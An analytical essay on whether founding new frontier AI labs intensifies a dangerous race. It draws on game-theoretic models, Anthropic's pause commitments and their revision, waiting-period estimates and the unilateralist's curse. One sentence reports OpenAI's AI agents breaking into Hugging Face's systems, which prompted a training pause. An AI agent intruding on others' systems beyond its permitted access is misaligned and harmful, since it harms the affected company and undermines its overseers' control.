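Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly an early arrival improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the winner's prize as a share of the industry's value. With Gan's numbers, the required reduction is 5.0% a month for two labs, 8.3% for three and 10.6% for four. If the labs followed a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, 0.25% would be enough.

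| Number of labs | Computing power spent on making models more capable | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

These figures are illustrations of the mechanism, not forecasts. Gan takes the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, and fits the model so that three labs choose to spend 50%. The table also assumes that the total danger at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each lab instead adds its own fixed amount of danger, labs don't necessarily race harder as their number grows, but the total danger still rises in every case Gan calculates, from one lab to five.

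In Gan's model, adding labs also makes competitors more likely to speed up when one lab slows down. With N labs, competitors respond to a small slowdown by slowing down too only if the winner's prize is more than N(N − 2) times the value that every surviving lab keeps whether or not it wins. This threshold is zero for two labs, three for three labs and eight for four.

Other models reach different conclusions about whether self-interested competitors could ever stop together. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) extend the 2013 model so that a catastrophe can be far worse than losing to a rival. If two states fear catastrophe enough, pausing is the best choice for each, although at some levels of fear each will pause only if it trusts the other to do so. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) likewise find that two evenly matched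 firms pause when their capabilities are not too far beyond what is safe, and that greater danger favours pausing.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about a race already under way: making the catastrophe worse doesn't deter anyone. Each side suffers the same harm whether it or its rival deploys the fatal system, so the harm cancels out of the decision about when to deploy.

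All three models have only two players, so they don't cover what would happen with a third. But they do affect how much the case against new labs can rest on agreements. If Roussel and colleagues are right, restraint depends on trust, and each new lab is another party the others must trust. If Tan is right, two labs are enough to keep a race going, so there would be no agreement for a third to undermine.

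A new lab also starts behind, and several of these studies find that those who are behind are tempted to gamble. When teams in the 2013 model know only their own capability, weak teams cut the most corners. In one version of the race between states, the laggard sees a chance to overtake the leader when the leader pauses. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found a similar pattern in people who chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, though the experiment didn't vary the number of rivals. The dangerous newcomer is therefore one that is behind but close enough to try to catch up. A lab with no hope of catching up may not be a concern, and FutureSearch's forecasts suggest that several recent labs are in that position.

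Economists have also found a reason there might be too few entrants. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that the advantage of moving first can lead firms to deploy AI too early, but that firms may also wait to learn from their rivals' experiments. Waiting makes sense for a company that wants to avoid an expensive mistake with a product. But opponents of new labs worry about founders who believe that the first lab to reach very powerful AI will win everything, and those founders have less reason to wait.

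### Whether entrants have sped up their rivals

The best first-hand evidence is Anthropic's decision to delay a release. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic could have seized "the ChatGPT moment" before OpenAI did, but chose to release later because it was unsure about being the company to "kick off a race". He thought the delay had cost Anthropic commercially. So the head of a new lab believed its product could speed up its competitors, and gave up money to avoid that.

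But the episode also shows how hard it is to separate one lab's effect from general progress, since OpenAI released ChatGPT anyway. An opponent of new labs can reply that OpenAI was once a new lab too, and that the race might have started later without it. Yet two companies had a similar product at about the same time, which suggests that the technology was ready and that somebody would have released a chatbot fairly soon. The remaining disagreement is over whether that would have taken months or years, and Amodei's account doesn't settle it.

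*Was Anthropic that strategically incompetent*, a forum post, notes that xAI was founded on March 9, 2023, before Anthropic had released its first Claude model. Claude's release therefore can't have prompted Musk to start xAI, though Anthropic's founding two years earlier and the money it raised could still have influenced him.

Faster progress in a period with more labs is also weak evidence. Amodei says that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, but he attributes this mainly to AI's growing ability to help build the next generation of AI. The billions of dollars invested in new labs are just as hard to interpret, because investors who expect more from AI will put more money into old and new labs alike. A competitor's internal release schedules from before and after a new lab's launch would be much better evidence, but companies keep them private.

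The evidence that competition puts pressure on labs in general is stronger. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies stated that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They have seen this pressure firsthand, but their statement doesn't attribute it to any particular lab. A sixth competitor may add little to the pressure from the first five.

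Labs can also resist the pressure. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had paused its model training after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's six-week delay was also voluntary, and no incident had prompted it. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports modelling in which that delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, partly because the company's other research continued.

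### Whether another founder would step in

A would-be founder may reply that holding back changes nothing, because someone else will found a similar lab. Suppose that six people could each start a lab, but there is only enough money and computing hardware for three. If one of the six holds back, the number of labs falls only if fewer than three of the other five go ahead. The chance of that is less than 1% if each of the five is 90% likely to go ahead, so the reply is almost entirely right in that case. If each is only 50% likely to go ahead, the chance rises to 50%, and one person's restraint reduces the number of labs by half a lab on average.

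The reply is therefore strongest when nobody else accepts the case for restraint. If all six people rely on it, three labs appear, but if four of them hold back, only two labs appear. The first three to hold back don't change the number of labs, and each could truthfully have said so. The fourth reduces it by one, but only because the other three also held back.

Gan's figures follow the same pattern. Going from five labs to four leaves the chance of catastrophe at 81%, so the fifth founder can say that staying out would achieve nothing. Going from four to three lowers the chance by 6 percentage points, and from three to two by another 22. Three people who held back would together lower it by 28 points, even though the first would have seen no effect.

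Having one lab fewer can also make the race easier to halt later, even if it does nothing to slow the race today. Governments may regulate the labs, the labs may negotiate, and some may fail. Whoever tries to halt the race will have to persuade, restrict or outlast every lab still in it. The founder's behaviour can also influence competitors. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a state that races makes its opponents more likely to race, so it shouldn't treat their racing as a fixed fact. The same could be true of a founder who enters because others are already competing.

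Fewer labs don't always make a halt easier, though. If the researchers and investors who would have started a new lab join an existing one instead, that lab may become richer, more influential and harder to restrain than two smaller ones. Some people who want to slow AI down also want to avoid concentrating power over it. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project has proposed delaying superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040, partly by spreading power across more companies and countries. The plan would also slow research and force labs to be more transparent, so it doesn't depend on competitors choosing to hold back.

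Foreign competitors limit the argument further. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that America can't pause because China won't. Lifland wants a pause, but he thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. Having fewer American labs could make it easier for them to agree among themselves, but China would still have to agree.

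## The case for founding a more careful lab

Defenders of a new lab argue that if nobody can stop the race, it matters who is in it. They say the founder can only choose between a frontier that includes a careful lab and one made up of less careful labs. In their view, critics compare the new lab with a world in which nobody builds dangerous AI, which no founder can bring about by staying out. Someone who holds this view can accept that AI may be catastrophic and that every extra competitor adds some pressure, and still believe that the new lab makes people safer on balance.

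Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that developers change the odds of disaster by how they train, test and guard their models, so building AI isn't like rolling dice with fixed odds. He says this led him to the theory behind Anthropic, that a company could build AI carefully, publish its safety methods and argue for regulation, and so make the total risk lower than if it didn't exist. He calls this a "race to the top", which he distinguishes from rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

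The argument depends on the premise that AI is coming anyway, which Anthropic mostly assumed in *Core views*. The company wrote in 2023 that it might prefer a transition lasting centuries but had to prepare for the one it expected, and it put the chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade at more than 10%. That forecast looks modest now, but members of Anthropic's founding team had helped to bring about the progress the company was predicting. By the company's own account, before founding Anthropic they worked out the scaling laws, which show that models improve predictably with more data and computing power, and led the effort to train GPT-3. They had good reason to expect AI to advance quickly, but we can't tell from that how quickly it would have advanced without them.

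### Who would take the founder's place

Suppose one more careful lab would raise the chance of a catastrophe by 3 percentage points, because it adds to the competition, and one more careless lab would raise it by 8. If the founder of the careful lab holds back, someone else starts a careless lab instead with probability q. Founding the careful lab then changes the risk by 3 − 8q points compared with holding back.

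| Chance that a careless lab takes the place (q) | Added risk if the founder holds back | Added risk if the founder goes ahead | Effect of founding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7.2 points | 3 points | 4.2 points safer |
| 50% | 4 points | 3 points | 1 point safer |
| 37.5% | 3 points | 3 points | none |
| 20% | 1.6 points | 3 points | 1.4 points more dangerous |

The numbers are invented, but they show that the same lab can be a good or bad idea depending on a probability nobody can measure. The answer depends just as much on the founder's opinion of their own lab. If the "careful" lab really added 6 points, founding it would be worthwhile only if q were above 75%.

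The table also assumes that the careful lab keeps the careless one out, perhaps by hiring the same researchers or using up the same investors' money. That may not happen. If founding the careful lab only lowers the chance of a careless one from 90% to 70%, it prevents 1.6 points of risk and adds 3 of its own. Total risk then rises by 1.4 points, unless the careful lab also makes its competitors safer by at least that much.

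A founder who is certain that careless labs will go ahead regardless can't claim to be replacing one of them. The founder has to argue instead that the new lab will improve the others or do something useful that they won't. Amodei defends this version of the case.

### Research on the strongest models

In *Core views*, Anthropic says a major reason it exists is the need for safety research on frontier models. Some of the worst problems may appear only in systems close to human level. Some safety methods work only on large models. One is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge. Anthropic also expects that if large models are very dangerous, only work on large models will produce convincing evidence of it. Researchers need to examine and retrain the model itself, so paying to use a competitor's model isn't enough.

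A lab can do some of this without selling anything. Anthropic trained its first Claude in the spring of 2022 and initially used it for safety research instead of releasing it.

The case for those early years is weaker if, as Amodei argues, researchers could have learned too little from the models of 2023 for a slowdown to be worthwhile. He compares working on their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria, and calls today's models an almost endless gold mine of insight. If he is right, much of the research benefit came about five years after Anthropic's founding, while the competition began earlier. A defender can fairly answer that a lab needs time to assemble its researchers, methods and computers.

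Outside specialists can now do some of this work without founding a competitor. Anthropic has begun hosting some as embedded evaluators, with access similar to an employee's. Their job is to check a lab's practices and help assess its models, which is narrower than running a research programme.

### Whether rivals copy a careful lab

Amodei says that many people have joined Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, and that he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates mention it. This is plausible, since labs compete hard for researchers. But he doesn't name the practices or the companies, and he has an obvious interest in the conclusion.

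Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is easier to check. The company published it in September 2023, setting out levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic was the first company to publish such a framework, that 11 others have followed, and that many modelled theirs on Anthropic's. OpenAI released its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published theirs around February 2025, though xAI's was a draft.

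Government pressure can explain much of why other labs published safety frameworks after Anthropic did. A few days after Google DeepMind published its framework, 16 companies at a summit in Seoul promised to produce similar documents by the next summit, held in February 2025. Even OpenAI's framework came soon after the British government had asked leading labs to publish their safety policies. Anthropic may still deserve some credit for the later frameworks, because it had shown governments what one could look like. Williams and Freund say that company frameworks also became a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union.

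The spread of the frameworks is fairly good evidence that Anthropic's template influenced other labs. It is weaker evidence that rivals would otherwise have published nothing, and weaker still that their models became safer, because writing a framework takes little effort. If a competitor delayed a profitable model to match Anthropic's safeguards, that would be much stronger evidence.

Rivals can also copy a careful lab when it relaxes its standards. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use the 2026 revision of Anthropic's policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, without adopting the new reports that Anthropic introduced to compensate. A founder's responsibility for such copying grows with the influence the founder claims to have over competitors.

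### A voice in policy and jobs for cautious researchers

A company that builds frontier models can get attention that outside critics may not. Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei's September call to slow down on the day he made it, although Nvidia's Jensen Huang had dissented two days earlier. Amodei also notes that the White House accord advocated steps similar to the embedded evaluators he proposed.

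But the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* had already asked the United States in July to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research. And a chief executive gives up little by agreeing in public that everyone should slow down.

Critics disagree about what Anthropic does with its influence. Williams and Freund think a company that blames competition for its weaker promises should push harder for regulation than Anthropic has. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses the company of lobbying for "self-serving regulation" and using its safety reputation to court investors and employees. The Center for AI Safety led the statement, which gained more than 1,000 signatories, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*. A company's influence on policy helps the public only if the company will use it against its own commercial interests,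 and a founder can't promise that future managers and shareholders will do so.

The benefit to cautious researchers is also mixed. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic moved more than 100 staff to safety work in the autumn of 2026. Few organisations have that many qualified people to move. But until then, those people had been working on something else, even though the company was known for safety.

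In notes titled *Anthropic*, Matuschak finds *Core views* unpersuasive, partly because it ignores the strong reasons that funders, founders and employees will have for speeding up, and doesn't explain why they would resist. A forum post, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, claims that this has already happened. It says that Anthropic's leaders gave early staff and investors the impression that the company would not push the frontier, and that the company later released models it described as doing so. If that is right, some people who joined out of caution have helped make AI more capable.

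### The power to slow down

A careful lab would be most valuable if it stopped when a model became too dangerous to develop further. Anthropic seemed to promise this in its 2023 policy, where it said it would pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time.

The promise always had an exception. Williams and Freund explain that its first version covered only an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. The second version was broader and let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass the same danger threshold without equivalent protection. Many readers still thought the promise was binding, and Anthropic didn't correct them.

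In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

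For its most capable models, Anthropic now commits to delay in two situations:

- **It is clearly ahead.** If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it still believes it has a significant lead.
- **Its competitors are all careful.** If every developer with such a model can make that case, Anthropic will delay as needed to match them.

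If only one competitor adopts a better safeguard, and Anthropic could do the same at a similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to catch up, but not necessarily to delay. The first situation may rarely arise because the leading labs' leads are so short. The second requires cooperation, and the lack of that cooperation led Anthropic to change the policy.

Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but later came round to it. They think a company with a pledge it won't honour is tempted to play down its models' risks, so it is better to be honest. They also note that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and will publish regular reports on the overall risk from its models. But they still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks.

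The company's reason for not stopping alone is also the reason for founding it. If a careful lab does good by being near the front, falling behind always looks like a loss for safety, so the founders can use the same argument each time they consider stopping. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, Roger Dearnaley illustrates the argument with an 80% chance that things go well if Anthropic develops AI quickly and a 60% chance if anyone else does. Stopping alone looks like a mistake on those numbers, but the full 20-point difference applies only if the careful lab is sure to finish first. If it is one of three labs with equal chances, its presence raises the chance of a good outcome from 60% to 67%, and the extra competition could easily cancel out that gain.

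Anthropic did hold back alone on a smaller scale nine months later. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining (the first and broadest stage of training) for its next model from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the main aims were to protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it, and to improve its alignment. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research into more capable ones.

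The AI Futures Project estimated how much time such measures would buy. Lifland gives these median results, which have wide uncertainty:

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| A 14-day wait for each new model, throughout the takeoff | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
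| A 60- to 90-day wait, which Amodei wants governments to require | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively |

Lifland thinks the first figure is slightly too low. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same project's model and found that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days. Waiting periods have a limited effect because researchers keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Even the 126-day delay from a 60-day wait is much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei has in mind.

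In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the 14-day offer to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and was about to use its computers for later stages anyway. Outsiders can't tell, though embedded evaluators might be able to.

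These estimates measure how much a lab can delay AI by slowing down alone. They leave out any influence on competitors, which the race to the top is supposed to provide. If OpenAI or Google DeepMind adopted a waiting period because Anthropic had, the experiment would delay AI by much more than 37 days. Amodei announced the experiment less than a week ago, so it is too early to know whether either will.

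### How founders come to believe they are needed

The claim that somebody worse will otherwise build AI is itself an estimate, and people can misjudge it just as they can misjudge the value of a lab. In the earlier example, founding a careful lab was worthwhile if q, the chance that a careless lab would otherwise take its place, was above 37.5%. Suppose q is actually 20%, so founding the lab would make the world more dangerous. If twenty possible founders estimate q independently, with errors that have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, each has about a 12% chance of putting it above 37.5%, and there is a 93% chance that at least one does. The highest of the twenty estimates will average about 48%.

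Whoever founds the lab will sincerely believe that it prevents something worse. Their decision also depends on how careful they expect to be, and someone who overestimates both the harm the lab would prevent and their own carefulness is especially likely to go ahead. OpenAI's founders also intended to be more careful than other developers.

Joseph Rotblat's case shows how such a belief can keep someone at work after the evidence has changed. Rotblat was a physicist whose fear of a German bomb led him to break his silence in 1939. He found the thought of using his knowledge to make such a weapon "abhorrent", according to the Nuclear Museum's *Manhattan Project Spotlight*. Portside recounts that in 1943 he nevertheless followed his colleague James Chadwick to Los Alamos, where the Manhattan Project was designing the bomb.

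*Joseph Rotblat* (Underwood, 2009) reports Rotblat's later explanation that he could see from the beginning that his reason for joining the Manhattan Project no longer really justified his being there. He stayed, unhappily, because "I could not be sure that the Germans would not find a shortcut". Towards the end of 1944 he learned that Germany had abandoned its project long before, and he resigned. The Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview* describes him as the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project for moral reasons.

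British atomic scientists had learned as early as the summer of 1943 that Germany was not going to get a bomb, according to the Federation of American Scientists' newsletter, FAS (1994). They seem to have made no great effort to tell their American colleagues, who did not accept what they did hear. Almost everyone at Los Alamos kept working after the threat of a German bomb, the original reason for the project, had gone.

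Rotblat's fear was mistaken but not foolish. According to The New York Review of Books, German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the Allies also had evidence about heavy water. If Germany had pressed on, an Allied decision to stay out could have been disastrous. When the rival is bad enough, even a small chance that it will win can justify taking part. In the example, if the careless lab added 80 points of risk instead of 8, founding the careful one would be worthwhile at any q above about 4%. This makes the argument powerful but easy to misuse, because someone who imagines a terrible enough rival needs hardly any evidence that it exists to justify taking part.

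Anyone founding a lab in 2026 knows there is a race, and has much better evidence of it than Rotblat had. Founders can use their competitors' products, and Amodei estimates that the leading American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. But founders still have to guess whether their own lab would keep out a worse one or improve those already competing, and they will never be able to observe how the frontier would have developed without it. Rotblat left when he eventually learned what the Germans had been doing. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he doesn't say what it would do if it concluded that its presence had made the race worse.

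## The case that the curse is the wrong model for founding a lab

A founder can also reject the comparison with the curse altogether. Bostrom and colleagues derived the curse from a model in which everyone wants the common good, the initiative is worth the same whoever carries it out, people make independent errors, and there is one act with a fixed value. Founding a lab breaks each of these assumptions to some degree. Sometimes this means the curse no longer applies, but often it still applies in a different form.

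### Founders who want more than the common good

Suppose a lab would do 1 unit of harm to the public but give its founder money and fame worth 1.5 units to them. A founder who weighs public harm and personal gain equally will go ahead even with perfect information. All twenty possible founders would do the same, and they would vote unanimously in favor. The curse, however, disappears once everyone knows the truth. Selfish motives can therefore produce far too many labs, but they do so through what economists call an externality, in which the founder gets the gains and other people bear the harm.

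*Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay about campaigning for AI systems that might deserve moral consideration, treats the curse as a special case of an externality, in which the people involved share goals. Talking to each other helps because they share those goals. A founder who wants the common good should be glad to learn that nineteen others think the lab is harmful, but one who wants profit has little reason to care and will change course only if the incentives change.

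Tan proposes two such changes for a race between two sides to deploy AGI: making a side that deploys an unsafe system liable for the harm to both, and sharing the prize. If the loser gets nothing, each side will deploy once the system is worth more than the cost of deploying it divided by the chance that it is safe. Promising the loser a quarter of the value doubles that threshold, and promising half removes any advantage in being first. Nobody could collect damages after human extinction, but Tan argues that liability would still help. A company can't tell beforehand how bad a failure would be, so the threat of paying for a smaller disaster would also discourage it from risking a larger one.

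Most founders probably have mixed motives. Even half a unit of private benefit would nearly double the chance that a given person founds the harmful lab.

Founders may also disagree about what the common good is. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) compares the proposals that AI executives published that summer and finds competing theories of the danger. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia fear that a few gatekeepers will control powerful AI, while Amodei fears that dangerous capabilities will spread faster than anyone can contain them. Zuckerberg and Huang might approve of a lab that lets anybody download its models and Amodei might object, even if all three expected the same consequences. They would then have no single V* to misjudge, and averaging their opinions would compromise between their values rather than improve an estimate. But some of their disagreement is factual,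 such as whether wider access helps defenders more than attackers, and people can be too optimistic about that.

The model therefore fits founders better the more sincerely they want to prevent a catastrophe. It doesn't explain any damage done by someone who starts a lab to get rich, though that damage may be greater.

### Founders who say they are more careful

The unilateralist's curse assumes that an action's effects don't depend on who takes it. This holds for Thomas Austin's release of rabbits in Australia, because they would have bred just as fast if a neighbour had released them. A lab's effects depend much more on who runs it, because its leaders decide how long to test a model, what to publish and when to stop. So a founder who says "we are more careful" is rejecting this assumption, and may be right.

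But the founder still has to estimate how careful the lab will be. Suppose twenty people could each found a lab, and the average lab would do 1 unit of harm, but some would be better than others. Each person estimates the value of their own lab, with errors that have a standard deviation of 1. The outcome depends on how much the labs' true values vary relative to these errors.

| Real differences between labs (standard deviation) | Value the most confident person expects | True value of that person's lab, on average | True value of all labs founded, on average |
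|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.9 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| 0.5 | +1.1 | −0.6 | −0.7 |
| 1 | +1.6 | +0.3 | −0.1 |
| 2 | +3.2 | +2.3 | +1.0 |

The first row is the original model. In the second, some labs really are safer, but the most confident person is still usually someone who has made a large error. That person's lab does good on average only when the real differences in safety reach about 0.84, and even in the third row the labs people start are slightly harmful on average. In the last row the founders' reply succeeds, because carefulness varies so much that a confident founder usually has good reason to be confident.

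These figures assume that people are as likely to underrate their own lab as to overrate it. If everyone overrated their own lab by 1 unit, the expected number of labs in the third row would rise from about five to ten, and their average value would fall from −0.1 to −0.4. The digital minds essay gives several reasons to expect such a bias, including people's attachment to their own ideas.

The experimental evidence is mixed. In *Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, Camerer and Lovallo (1999) had participants decide whether to enter a market with room for only a few winners. The experiment ranked entrants by chance in some rounds and by their scores on puzzles or a quiz in others. More people entered when rank depended on skill, and the difference was largest among those who had volunteered knowing that skill would matter. They seemed to forget that their competitors had volunteered for the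 same reason. Would-be founders of careful labs select themselves in a similar way.

But six of the eight original sessions included only men. Danková and Servátka (2019), in *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, repeated the experiment with 59 men and 59 women and could not reproduce the main result. Their volunteers entered less often when they knew skill would matter. The original finding is therefore not reliable enough to show that lab founders overrate themselves.

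Even without any general bias, the people who found labs may be those with worse judgment. The digital minds essay points out that people with poor judgment will take harmful steps more often, and will probably carry them out worse too. Suppose ten of the twenty possible founders judge well, with errors half the usual size, and ten judge badly, with errors one and a half times the usual size. Someone with good judgment would found the harmful lab 2% of the time and someone with bad judgment 25% of the time, so those with bad judgment would found more than nine in ten of the harmful labs. A person who misjudges whether to start a lab may also misjudge whether a model is ready to release. If so, the value of a lab does depend on who founds it, but the people who act would tend to lower that value, not raise it as founders claim.

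Tan shows how much a belief in one's own carefulness can matter in a race. A side that thinks it is safer than its rival gains an extra reason to deploy first, which Tan calls the saviour premium:

D(π_self − π_rival)

D is the cost of a catastrophe, and each π is the deciding side's estimate of the chance that one side's AI is safe. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 100 units and deployment costs 10. A side that thinks its own AI is 90% likely to be safe and its rival's 80% gets a premium of 10 units. That covers the cost of deployment, so that side would deploy even a system with no economic value to keep the rival from going first. The premium grows with D, so those who fear a catastrophe most have the strongest reason to race, provided they think they are the safer side.

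Tan calls this the unilateralist's curse, but that uses the term loosely, since the model has only two players and nobody's random error decides the outcome. The problem arises because each side can believe it is the safer one, and at least one must be wrong. Tan finds this kind of justification in the public statements of Amodei, Musk and Altman.

### Shared errors and the timing of a founding

If founders' errors are correlated, a founding becomes less likely, but a majority opinion also becomes less reliable. In an extreme example from a comment on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* (Hornbein, 2020), a forum post defending people who act alone, nine in ten people take their opinion from the same guru, so their majority amounts to one person's view. If the remaining tenth follow many different teachers and all conclude that the guru is wrong, their agreement is stronger evidence.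 A founder who disagrees with most AI researchers could therefore reasonably ask how many of them reached their position independently. The commenter advised people to think independently but still "act multilaterally".

The assumption of a single act with a fixed value also fails, because the value of a new lab depends on how many already exist and when it starts. The curse still applies to timing, which is all that many founders think they are deciding, since they see labs like theirs as inevitable. If twenty people estimate the best year to start, with errors that have a standard deviation of two years, the earliest estimate will on average be almost four years too early. The digital minds essay therefore advises people to treat being first as evidence that they are acting too soon.

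A founder can also change course later, by closing the lab or keeping it behind the frontier. This limits the damage from a bad founding only if the person in charge recognises the mistake, and that person is usually the same optimist who founded the lab.

### Whether history favours people who act alone

Hornbein thinks the curse does more good than harm. The post's examples of people who did good by acting alone include Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands; Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery; Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis; and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who dismissed a false warning of American missiles in 1983. Hornbein argues that such people are already held back because most of us conform to the group and stay loyal to our friends, dissenters can lose promotions or their lives, and better ways of doing things are hard to find.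 In Hornbein's view, a general principle of conformity would slow progress further. Hornbein wants people who oppose an action to give "arguments about specific harms, not vague heuristics".

Bostrom and colleagues concede part of this. They write that if one "backtests" their principle on history, it is "not at all clear" that following it would have made things better. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most of the other people with access presumably thought a leak would not serve the common good. If Ellsberg had imagined a vote among them and followed the result, he would have kept quiet.

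"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" offers three replies to the objection that acting alone has often done good. People may remember the cases where it worked and forget the rest, especially if the successes were rare but spectacular. Daniel Ellsberg, when deciding whether to leak the Pentagon Papers, could also have imagined a wider vote that included outsiders, many of whom might have wanted him to publish. And the curse may be real even if acting alone has done more good than harm, because where people were far too deferential for other reasons, it would have pushed them closer to the right amount of independence.

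The last reply is the most convincing, but it means the principle would have done harm in those deferential times. Bostrom and colleagues accept this and suggest that the principle suits modern science better, because scientists now win honours and prizes for originality.

Many of Hornbein's examples don't test the curse. Tubman and Schindler were resisting people with evil aims, whereas the model is about well-meaning colleagues who disagree. A commenter makes a similar objection about Ellsberg, since many of those who kept the papers secret had taken part in what the papers exposed. The harm from being wrong also varies widely. If Semmelweis had been mistaken, doctors would have washed their hands unnecessarily. Hornbein accepts that sharing weapons technology calls for more caution, but argues that people understand those dangers and that altruists acting alone are at most a minor factor.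 That describes frontier AI poorly, because experts dispute the danger and several founders say they acted for the good of humanity.

### Whether anything holds founders back

If strong pressures already discouraged people from founding labs, the curse might only offset them. But while Ellsberg risked prison, a well-known AI researcher who starts a lab can expect a warmer reception. Dean reports that Discovery Loop received thousands of job applications within 24 hours of its launch, and that the founders held more than 400 interviews before they had an office. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun both invested, although they disagree publicly about whether AI threatens humanity. Alphabet also invested, which suggests that Dean kept its support after leaving Google to start a lab.

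Money is a more serious constraint, though it seems to be weakening. Axios warned in November 2025 that even big-name founders could struggle to raise it. A year later Mirendil (2026), a new lab that builds tools for AI research, announced that it had raised $1 billion. It also reported that one researcher working with AI agents had trained a competitive coding model from scratch in three and a half months, using less than $10 million of computing power. A coding model is far from a frontier system, and the leading labs still spend much more. But if agents keep making this work cheaper, more people will be able to found a lab without anyone else's approval.

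The cost of computing power holds back good labs as readily as harmful ones. Disapproval from people who worry about AI could even leave a worse set of founders, because it mainly deters those who care what such people think. Pressures like those Ellsberg and Galileo faced seem weak for lab founders, so this defence of acting alone gives them little support.

Armstrong accepts the mathematics of the curse but thinks society's institutions often manage it without anyone having to reason about it. A single city could perhaps afford to start cooling the planet, for example, but he doubts that one would do so over the world's objections. He expects countries to settle such questions through long negotiations in which they share their estimates and overrule a few objectors.

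Institutions adapt to problems they have met before, so Armstrong makes an exception for new ones, including future AI. Governments in the 1920s were badly equipped to catch pollution, and leaded petrol did enormous damage. Researchers who made flu viruses more dangerous to study them relied on safety reviews designed for ordinary experiments. Governments have begun to regulate frontier models since Armstrong wrote in 2016, which weakens his reason for the exception, but most of these rules apply only once a lab exists.

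### If the lab might be good

Some people who favour rapid AI development object that the curse is mainly a problem when an initiative is harmful, and that it usually helps good initiatives go ahead. Calling the founding of a lab a case of the curse therefore assumes that the lab is harmful, which is the point in dispute.

The objection is correct that the formula cannot show whether a lab is harmful. But the founder doesn't know either, and has to choose a policy that works across both possibilities. Suppose half of all proposed labs would do 1 unit of good and half 1 unit of harm. If one randomly chosen person decides on each lab, the average gain is 0.34 units. If any of twenty people can go ahead, the average gain falls to 0.02, because somebody founds almost every lab, good or bad.

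The answer changes if enough proposals are good. When nine in ten are, letting any of the twenty go ahead gives an average gain of 0.80, compared with 0.74 when one person decides. The two policies are equal when about 84% of proposals are good. Hornbein and Bostrom could agree about the mathematics and still disagree about how often bold ideas turn out well. Ordinary inventions may well exceed that 84% threshold, but a founder needs evidence about labs to show that frontier labs do too, and the history of hand-washing doesn't provide it.

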